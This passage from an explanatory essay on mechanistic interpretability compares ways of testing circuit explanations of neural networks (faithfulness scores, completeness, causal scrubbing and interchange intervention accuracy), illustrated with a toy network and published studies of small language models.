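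The better ablation method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. These are different interventional queries, and a circuit may answer one correctly but not the other.

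Taking the value from another input also keeps whatever the inputs have in common, but it adds information specific to the other input. Miller and colleagues tested this in Pythia 2.8B, a language model that had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every component's value with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values carried information about the wrong sport.

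In the toy network, E2's circuit leaves out h2 and h4. Since nothing reads h4, only the value we give to h2 matters:

| Value given to h2 | How often E2's circuit matches the network |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
| Its average, 0.5 | Always |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 7/8 of the time |
| 1 | 3/4 of the time |

The circuit can fail only on (0,1), where h1 is 0 and the output should be 0, and it fails there if h2 is 1. A randomly chosen input sets h2 to 1 half the time, and (0,1) is one input in four, so the circuit fails 1/8 of the time. When h2 is set to its average instead, the output neuron adds 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 on (0,1), which is below its threshold of 3, so the output is still correct. All four figures are correct, and each describes a different intervention. A researcher who reported only the first would see no sign that h2 matters.

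Even when a network's algorithm is known, which circuit is correct can depend on the kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this on transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from short hand-written programs. One of them outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are an x. An attention head in this network reads the input only to learn the positions of the characters. Zero ablation of the connection from the input to this head destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every text, so under this ablation the connection does not belong. Conmy and colleagues had earlier graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms relied on values from other inputs,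 and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When the algorithms were adapted where necessary to work on edges and graded against the circuit for their own kind of ablation, all three scored perfectly.

### Backups, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues knew that their score could miss something like h2. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They named these heads backup name movers and added them to the circuit, even though a simpler circuit without them was about as faithful.

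They therefore proposed a second criterion, completeness. Take any subset K of the circuit C, and remove it both from the circuit and from the whole model M. The two should still perform alike, so the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. Here F is the average logit difference. In the toy network with zero ablation, removing h1 from E2's circuit leaves only h3, which outputs 0 on (1,1). Removing h1 from the whole network leaves h2 in place, and the output is still 1. E2's circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it matched the network on every input.

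A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random subsets and subsets containing all the heads of one type had small scores. A search that added one component at a time to maximize the mismatch found subsets that scored up to 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. The circuit was clearly incomplete, though it would have looked complete on most of the subsets they tried.

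The third criterion, minimality, tests whether the circuit contains unnecessary components. For each component, there should be some set K of other components such that removing the component after K changes the circuit's performance. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Some recent papers use "completeness" for a simpler test of necessity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it leaves no more of the behaviour than ablating the whole model. E2's circuit passes this test under zero ablation, since removing h1 and h3 together makes the output 0. Removing the whole circuit at once can therefore hide a backup for one of its members.

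The simpler test still detects some redundancy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. Their faithfulness averaged 1.01, where 1 is a perfect match, and ablating a circuit typically cut the probability of the target word to about 12% of its original value. For some prompts, though, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of that probability intact. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a related result for Llama-3B under zero ablation. On several languages, keeping only a comparison group of heads preserved more of the model's accuracy than keeping only the circuit, yet removing the comparison group did much less damage than removing the circuit.

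Backups also distort the ranking of components. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much GPT-2's performance fell when either the name movers or their backups were replaced. The drop was 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers, which made the backups look more important. When some later components were also held at their original values to stop them from compensating, the drop was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

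### How good is 87%?

A faithfulness percentage means little without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides comparisons through statistical tests. Its sufficiency test compares a circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model.

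They also devised three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the whole model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

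Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and so did a circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of this last circuit without making it less faithful.

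A pass on equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. They also found that in necessity tests using values from corrupted prompts, knocking out the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

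### Benchmarks and newer measures

Researchers have since standardised some of the choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with two parts, one of which compares methods for finding circuits. It pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupt prompt, on the grounds that this pairing largely defines the task. If the corrupt prompt replaces a name with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is easier than producing it unaided. The benchmark also corrects for how well the model does with nothing left:

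f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. We can apply the same correction to the toy network, using the rate of agreement instead of the logit difference. If we take all the components' values from a randomly chosen input, the output agrees with the right output 5/8 of the time by chance. E2's agreement rate of 7/8 then becomes a corrected score of (7/8 − 5/8) / (1 − 5/8), or 2/3.

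The benchmark also separated two aims that earlier studies had mixed: finding the components that help the model do the task, and finding every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. It computes f for circuits of many sizes and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

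Results from a competition on the benchmark show how far the two aims diverge. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for a leading method, EAP-IG-inputs, on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, a model from Google. No single series of circuits could achieve both scores, because a curve that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.20 away from 1. The circuits with the CPR of 3.20 prefer the right name about three times as strongly as the model does, so they describe the model poorly even though they do the task very well.

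Both measures give every circuit size the same weight. In an example from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one circuit-finding method succeeds from the smallest circuits onward, while another recovers nothing until its circuits include about 1% of the model and then overshoots. Equal weighting ranks the second method higher, but their own summary, which gives small circuits more weight, ranks the first higher. They also propose reporting necessity, which they call "kill", and "net", which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. Methods tend to do well on faithfulness if they choose circuits by ablating everything else, and on kill if they ablate the circuit itself.

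Ablating one task's circuit can do large damage to other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of these circuits were necessary, but largely because they shared MLPs that the model needs whatever the task. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much from prompt to prompt that it is hard to say a task has a single circuit.

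A faithful circuit also may not be the only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. The circuits looked different for rare and common words, but most could replace one another. The usual way of scoring circuits had helped make these differences easy to misread. Accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when the researchers kept all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, rather than only the edges the search had selected.

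Conversely, one faithful circuit can cover several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A single circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Even within one task, circuits often failed on prompts with a different wording or length. Only 43 of 136 pairs of such variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. One circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the variation between prompts that Miller and colleagues found may therefore come from different mechanisms, which a single average cannot describe.

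### Which queries the score covers

A faithfulness score estimates the network's average output over a chosen set of prompts when everything outside the circuit is set by a chosen rule. This is an interventional query specific to those prompts and that rule. Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore give scores for different queries, and neither score measures the effect of removing the circuit itself. Completeness covers many more interventional queries, but researchers can test only a small share of them.

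The faithfulness score compares outputs, but it does not test whether an explanation answers ordinary input-output queries correctly. Explanation E1 of the toy network answers all of these queries correctly, but it can't be scored because it specifies no components to ablate.

The score does not test answers to local queries. E4 makes a false claim about h4 but scores 100%, as E3 does, because the output is the same under every ablation whether or not we count h4 as part of E4's circuit. Likewise, the indirect-object circuit would still score 87% if we swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the heads that detect repeated names, because the procedure uses only the list of components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test where a circuit is, not what its components do, and proposes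 a benchmark for the descriptions.

It is less clear whether a faithfulness score answers counterfactual queries. Each run of the test shows what the output on one prompt would have been if the components outside the circuit had taken other values. Researchers have the results for each prompt before they average them, and could publish them. The average alone can be badly misleading. If every prompt has the same logit difference in the whole model, a circuit that recovers 50% of it on half the prompts and 150% on the other half scores 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

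## What question does causal scrubbing answer?

A faithfulness score depends only on which components are in the circuit, so it cannot detect a wrong description of what one of them does. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that also uses these descriptions. If a component matters only because it carries one piece of information, the network should do its task as well as before when we replace the component's activation with its activation on any other input that shares that information.

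### Making every replacement the hypothesis allows

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts: the network's graph, the graph of a simpler high-level model, and a matching that pairs each high-level variable with a component of the network. Unmatched components are unimportant under the hypothesis. The matching doesn't include an alignment map, so it doesn't specify which activation stands for which value.

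In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C are hypothesized not to matter. This hypothesis allows us to replace A's activation on the input 5, 6, 7 with its activation on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. We can also replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

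Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, compare a hypothesis to a blacklist, which rules out some replacements and allows all others. Their algorithm makes as many of the allowed replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and find the components that feed it directly.
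3. For each important one, draw a new input on which the matching high-level variable has the same value as on the reference input. Go back to step 2 for that component, with the new input as its reference.
4. For the unimportant ones, draw a single random input and use their activations on it.
5. When every important path has reached the network's input, compute the output from this mixture of activations.
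6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

Causal scrubbing answers an interventional question about how well the network performs, on average, when we scramble everything that is irrelevant according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should be about the same as for the untouched network.

Causal scrubbing always takes replacement values from other inputs and never uses zeros or averages. Redwood Research argues that this fits what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant, which is that it doesn't matter which of the component's usual activations occurs on a particular input. The network might still not work without the component, since later components may rely on its usual range of activations.

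### A separate copy for every path

In an ordinary run, every component that reads a given component receives the same activation from it. In causal scrubbing, two components that read the same third component can receive different activations from it, because step 3 draws an input separately for each of them. This is equivalent to redrawing the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the components for every path from input to output, and giving each path its own input. Redwood's researchers call this treeification.

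Treeification makes the test stricter because each use of a value can be replaced separately. Suppose that p and q both copy a number h, the output is p − q, and the hypothesis is that p and q carry only the sign of h. If we replace h once for both p and q, the output is still 0 and the hypothesis passes. With treeification, we can give p a 3 and q an 8, because the two numbers have the same sign. The output is then −5, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

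In the worst case, the computing time for causal scrubbing grows exponentially with the size of the explanation, as Redwood Research confirmed in reply to a reader's question. If an explanation has three important components in each of ten layers, and each component takes input from all three in the layer before, there are 3^10, or 59,049, paths through it. Unimportant components add little computing time because the algorithm doesn't trace the paths leading into them.

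### The score, and what it makes of the toy network

Researchers usually measure performance with a loss, a number that rises as a network's predictions get worse. They convert the loss of the scrubbed network into a percentage of loss recovered:

100 × (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_network − L_random)

L_network is the loss of the untouched network, and L_random is its loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means the scrubbed network's loss equals L_random. Scores can fall below 0% or above 100%.

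We can apply the test to explanation E2 of the toy network, which treats h2 as irrelevant. On any reference input, h1 and h3 keep their values because they come from inputs with the right a and the right b, while h2 comes from a random input. This is equivalent to the faithfulness test that set h2 to its value on a random input, so the output is again wrong 1/8 of the time.

Each of these errors turns a 0 into a 1, so the mean output rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and the test detects E2's mistake about h2. If the loss is the share of wrong outputs, it is 0 for the network, 1/8 after scrubbing and 3/8 with shuffled answers. E2 therefore recovers 67%, the same as its corrected faithfulness score. E3 recovers 100% because it includes h2 as a copy of a, so scrubbing must take h2 from an input with the right value of a.

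E2 can also pass if we read it as a claim about the signal for a, wherever that signal is in the network. Researchers may rewrite the network's graph before the test, as long as it still computes the same function. One common rewrite merges several components into one. If we merge h1 and h2, they always take their values from the same input, so scrubbing changes nothing.

### Induction in a small language model

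One of the two original studies examined a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The model could do induction, which means continuing a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, such as "D", "urs" and "ley" for the name "Dursley". If a passage mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", induction predicts "ley".

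An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can attend to. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so the first "ley" carries the mark "urs". At the second "urs", the query of an induction head in the second layer matches that mark, so the head copies "ley".

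*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* turns this account into three claims about the induction heads. The queries and values at each position depend only on the token there, and the keys depend only on the first-layer head that marks previous tokens. The researchers tested the claims on web text that stopped at tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The study used the higher loss as the zero point of its scale.

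The researchers first scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately, then all at once. The three claims together recovered only 35% of the difference, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194, so the researchers refined the account four times.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Also include the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
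| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but for queries, treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The queries had the lowest score, and most of the refinements concern their inputs. The second refinement allows for longer matches, since in the example both "D" and "urs" have occurred before. The third came from finding that three heads in the first layer often attend to earlier copies of the current token, and that their attention on a single text is very different from their average attention.

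The third refinement scored highest, but the researchers weren't satisfied with it because it doesn't specify what the four heads do. The fourth refinement scored five percentage points lower, but it specifies that for three of the heads, attending to an earlier copy of a token has nearly the same effect as attending to the token itself.

Even the fourth hypothesis covers only part of what an explanation could include. In this study, every variable in the high-level model passed on everything it received. The scores therefore test which routes information takes through the network, not what any component computes from it. They are close to a faithfulness score for a circuit made of whole paths.

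### Balanced parentheses

The other study did test claims about what components compute. It examined a transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening parenthesis.

The researchers first hypothesized that two heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks that the nesting depth never drops below zero. This hypothesis recovered 88%. They then noticed that the first two heads also responded to strings that start with a closing parenthesis. Adding this check to the description raised the score to 93%. The researchers could not have told from the 88% alone that the first description was wrong, because most strings that pass one version of the check also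 pass the other.

The next hypotheses specified how the heads get their information. The researchers proposed that the first two heads rely on an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses, which recovered 88%. For the third head, they proposed a separate check at every position, which recovered 77%. This rose to 84% when they accounted for the earlier head also attending somewhat to the wrong side of each position. All the claims combined scored 72%, and Redwood Research concluded from this that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways.

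Part of the fall comes from the number of replacements. The combined hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of which feed the third head. That head's output indicates an unbalanced string if there is a problem at any position, so one misleading activation among the 42 can change the answer.

The 72% score is hard to judge. The network's own loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, so 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, which is a score of 87%. The researchers acknowledged the problem and said they should have reported this comparison, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network remains extremely confident, so each of its errors adds a lot to the loss, and they expected it to beat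 the constant guess easily if its confidence were recalibrated.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He could no longer tell whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right with minor factors missing, or basically wrong. He suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the network.

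### How false hypotheses pass

A false hypothesis can score 100% if it allows no replacements. Suppose someone claims that h1, h2 and h3 in the toy network each carry both input bits, a and b. This is false, because h1 carries no information about b. But the only input that agrees with the reference input on both bits is the reference input itself, so every component keeps its activation and the output never changes. A score therefore means little unless we also know how much the test was allowed to replace. Redwood's researchers prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but did not define a measure of specificity.

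Errors can also cancel in the average. For example, a network might compute y = a XOR b, and a hypothesis might claim that nothing about the input matters. Scrubbing then replaces each output with the network's output on a random input. The mean output is 1/2 before and after, so comparing means doesn't reveal that the hypothesis is wrong. Scoring each output against the correct answer does, because the share of wrong outputs rises from 0 to 1/2.

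Comparing outputs with the correct answers is less useful if the network itself makes mistakes. Suppose a network is meant to add several digits and a final number, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. Someone claims that the final number doesn't matter. After scrubbing, the answer is correct a quarter of the time, 2 too high half the time and 4 too high a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the score is 100% recovered even though the claim is false.

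Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input would expose both mistakes. Redwood's researchers chose to compare averages because a comparison on each input would also require explaining random noise in the network's behaviour. Some of them later began to look at individual inputs as well.

The parentheses study found a misleading gain. The researchers split what the third head reads at each position into four parts and drew some of them from different inputs. This more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77% to 84% because the mixing diluted signals that caused the head to make errors. They rejected the improvement because the same hypothesis also allows drawing all four parts from the same input, which gives 77% again. As a remedy, they proposed letting an opponent choose among the allowed replacements, but they had not worked out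 how to do this in general.

A further gap is that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model. It uses that model only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and then checks that the network's performance stays the same. It doesn't check any prediction that the output will change. Take E3 and replace its OR with AND:

y = h1 AND h2 AND h3, where h1 and h2 both equal a, and h3 = b

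This version allows the same replacements as E3, so it also scores 100%. But if we set h1 to 0 on the input (1,1), this version predicts 0, while the network outputs 1. The algorithm never computes the high-level model's output, so we could replace the formula with h1 OR h3, which is wrong on two of the four ordinary inputs, and the score would still be 100%. A perfect score supports a claim about which information matters and which components carry it, but not about the rule that combines the information.

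For the same reason, causal scrubbing only partly tests the labels on the components. If we label h1 as NOT a instead of a, the same inputs count as equivalent, so the score doesn't change. The algorithm doesn't test E4's false claim about h4 at all, because it works backwards from the output and never reaches h4.

### Which limits are essential

A reader asked Redwood Research whether causal scrubbing could include interventions that should change the network's behaviour. One of the developers replied that this might be a good idea, but that such interventions could put the network into states that never occur on real inputs, so a correct account of how the network normally works might fail the test. Another researcher who had worked with the method didn't consider the exclusion of these interventions fundamental, and said that nobody had got around to writing up the extension. Interchange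 interventions on both the network and the model that explains it are one way to test predictions about how behaviour should change.

Redwood Research also considered some of the other limits fixable. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly, which is a problem if a component represents a continuous quantity such as a proportion. A generalised version would make some swaps more likely than others, though it raises other conceptual problems. The dataset may also contain no second input with the right property, so researchers would have to generate some.

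Two features that always occur together in the data are harder to distinguish. If the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), the test cannot show whether h1 carries a or b. More generally, the researchers don't expect any test of this kind to guarantee that a hypothesis is true. They compare interpretability explanations to arguments that a later argument can overturn.

### Use and criticism since

In a retrospective comment on the post, Shlegeris called the work a solid contribution but said its main result was negative, in that it helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability research a few months later. He thought others had rarely adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he believed they really were bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with decent success on very small models, and that an explanation of how one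 network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

Causal scrubbing's influence on how researchers ablate components has lasted longer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making it common to replace a component's activations with those from other inputs instead of with averages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour.

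Causal scrubbing makes two kinds of replacement, but summaries tend to mention only one. The review describes swaps between inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, whereas *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes interventions on the parts that the hypothesis leaves out. The second description alone would make causal scrubbing almost the same as a faithfulness score. *Unboxing the Black Box* also notes that causal scrubbing performs fewer interventions than other methods because the hypothesis restricts which ones are allowed.

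Researchers still treat causal scrubbing as a demanding standard, even when they don't meet it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that the circuits would be small enough to follow by hand. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string in Python code with the right quotation mark. The circuits performed their tasks even when the researchers replaced everything else with averages, but the researchers acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

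One difficulty is that a neuron can be active to different degrees. If its description is only "active inside a list", causal scrubbing may swap a weak activation for a strong one, and the output should stay about the same. Gao and colleagues tested a related requirement by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could often still do their tasks, though the results were noisy. Some nodes seemed understandable but needed more than two values. One such node had different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

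## What question does interchange intervention accuracy answer?

Causal scrubbing gave a score of 100% to the false version of E3 with AND in place of OR, because it only makes replacements that should leave the high-level model's output unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also covers replacements that should change the output. Researchers make each replacement in both the network and the high-level model, and IIA is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

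IIA is one of many ways to measure how close an explanation comes to being a causal abstraction of the network. Its value depends on several choices, and each choice changes which queries the score covers.

### From exact to approximate agreement

Causal abstraction requires that, for every input u and every allowed intervention i, running the network and then translating the result gives the same high-level state as translating first and then running the high-level model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* argues that high-level models in science generally come close to this condition without meeting it. Its main example is a climate model that reduces maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures to two variables, one of which indicates El Niño. This model predicts the effects of wind on temperature only approximately.

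To measure the gap, we need a distance d between two high-level states. The strictest measure takes the largest distance over all inputs and allowed interventions:

max over i and u of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

The paper uses the translation of inputs τ_U that makes this number smallest. If the result is α, every prediction of the high-level model is within α of the truth, and an α of 0 recovers the exact condition. A second measure averages over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, but still takes the worst case over interventions. A third, for cases where only serious errors matter, reports how often the distance reaches some threshold.

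We can compute these for E2, the explanation of the toy network as y = h1 AND h3. The distance is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree, and the four allowed interventions set either h1 or h3 to either 0 or 1. E2 gives the wrong output only on the input (1,1) with h1 set to 0.

| How we combine the errors | E2's error |
|---|---|
| Worst intervention, worst input | 1 |
| Worst intervention, average over inputs | 1/4 |
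| Average over interventions and inputs | 1/16 |

The first number would suit someone who needs to rely on every answer, and the last would suit someone who expects to use all four interventions equally often and can tolerate an occasional error.

Averaging over interventions is sometimes reasonable. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives the example of setting a room to 70°F. A heater with a fan will spread the warmth fairly evenly, although in principle we could also reach 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. The paper therefore adds an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention is the one that carries out a given high-level intervention. It averages over these low-level interventions but still reports the worst result across high-level interventions.

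Researchers also choose the distance. In another of the paper's examples, one researcher cares about predicting people's height and another about predicting their gender, so each gives the other's variable a weight of zero. E4's error also depends on the weights, because E4 is right about the output and wrong about h4. Its error is 0 by every measure in the table if h4 has a weight of zero, but its worst-case error is 1 if h4 counts as much as the output.

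### Three choices

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues put these measures into one general form:

S over i ~ P of Sim(τ(M_L(i)), M_H(ω(i)))

Supplying an input now counts as one of the interventions, so u no longer appears separately. Sim measures how similar the two resulting states are, P is a distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the comparisons into one number.

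An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice of statistic matters. A low-level model adds two whole numbers, and a high-level model can only add multiples of ten. We translate low-level values into high-level ones by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the low-level answer is 42, which becomes 40, while the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and otherwise it is 0. The mean error is therefore 4.5, as they report. For the same comparisons, the worst-case error is 10, and the two answers match exactly 55% of the time.

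Each of the three choices selects a class of queries:

| Choice | Option | Queries that the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Compare outputs only | Queries about the output |
| | Compare every high-level variable | Queries about internal components as well |
| Distribution | Only supply inputs | Queries with no internal change |
| | Also swap in components' values from other inputs | Interventional queries, for values that occur on real inputs |
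| Statistic | Mean | How the explanation does on average |
| | Worst case | Every individual case, including counterfactual queries about a single input |

The second choice can leave out a network's internals, as it does in LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. LIME's score has the general form, with all the probability on supplying nearby inputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically, however much their internals differ.

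Causal scrubbing can be written in the same form as interchange intervention accuracy, but a much simpler model then replaces the researcher's proposed algorithm as the high-level model in the formula. This simpler model has an on/off variable for whether scrubbing has taken place, and it predicts that scrubbing will leave the output unchanged.

### One matched intervention

IIA compares outputs only, draws its interventions from interchange interventions, and takes the mean. The network runs on a base input b, while the component we are testing takes the value it has on a source input s. If Z is a part of the network and X is the high-level variable that supposedly matches it, then

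IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[M_L(b, Z ← Z(s)) = M_H(b, X ← X(s))]

D is the set of pairs (b, s) in the test, and M_L and M_H here stand for the models' outputs. The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every base were its own source, the swaps would change nothing, and IIA would be the explanation's accuracy on ordinary input-output queries.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, includes the example hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, and that some part of its internal state stands for the carried 1. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

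1. In the high-level model, 7 + 5 is 12, so the carry on the base input is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. On the source input, 0 + 7 is 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Run the high-level model on 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the units digit is still 2, and the answer is 32.
4. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and record the part of its state that supposedly holds the carry.
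5. Run the language model on 17 + 25 with the recorded value in place of its own. If it answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

An answer of 42 would suggest that this part of the state has no effect on the answer, and 77 would suggest that it holds the whole answer to the source problem. Since 32 isn't the answer to either problem, the model is unlikely to produce it by copying one of those answers.

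Both models use the same source input, so the activation on 30 + 47 stands for whatever value the carry has on that input. This means nobody had to work out separately which activations mean "carry 1" and which mean "carry 0". The alignment map therefore covers only activations that some input produces.

### The toy network's scores

We can calculate E2's accuracy exactly. The base input has bits a and b, the source input has bits a′ and b′, and we assume all 16 pairs of inputs are equally likely.

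| Component swapped | Network's output | E2's output | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (a′ OR a) AND b | a′ AND b | 7/8 |
| h3 | a AND b′ | a AND b′ | 1 |

In the first row, the outputs differ only when a is 1, a′ is 0 and b is 1, which happens in two of the 16 pairs.

To report one number for E2, a researcher has to decide how often to swap each component. If we swap h1 in a share p of the tests and h3 in the rest, the average accuracy is 1 − p/8. Equal shares give 15/16, or about 94%. Swapping h1 in only 8% of the tests gives 99%, although neither the network nor the explanation has changed.

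The score of 7/8 also makes E2 look better than it is, because most of the 16 swaps of h1 are easy to get right. E2 predicts that the swap will change the output in only four cases, and it is wrong in two of them. An explanation in which h1 has no effect would also score 7/8, since it would be wrong only when a is 0, a′ is 1 and b is 1. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the explanation predicts a change and what an explanation that never predicts one would score.

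Swapping h1 and h2 together tests E2 as a claim about the signal for a, and gives an accuracy of 1. E3 scores 1 whichever components we swap. The version of E3 with AND scores 3/4 when we swap h1, because it gives the wrong output whenever b is 1 and a′ differs from a. IIA therefore detects the mistake that causal scrubbing missed.

### Learning where a variable is

So far, we have assumed that each high-level variable matches a known component. In a trained network, the information about a variable may instead be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries other information.

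Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that computes x1 AND x2. It has two neurons, and each contains a mixture of both inputs because the coordinates are tilted by 20°:

n1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2

n2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The model outputs 1 when 1.28 n1 + 0.60 n2 equals 2, which happens only when x1 and x2 are both 1. Suppose we match n1 with x1. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, so that replacing the base's n1 with the source's should change x1 from 0 to 1. The predicted output is then 1, because x1 and x2 would both be 1. But n1 is 0.94 on the source and n2 is 0.94 on the base, so the weighted sum is about 1.77 and the model outputs 0. The explanation fails this test even though the model does compute x1 AND x2. If we rotate the coordinates back by 20°, swap only the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, the output is 1, as predicted.

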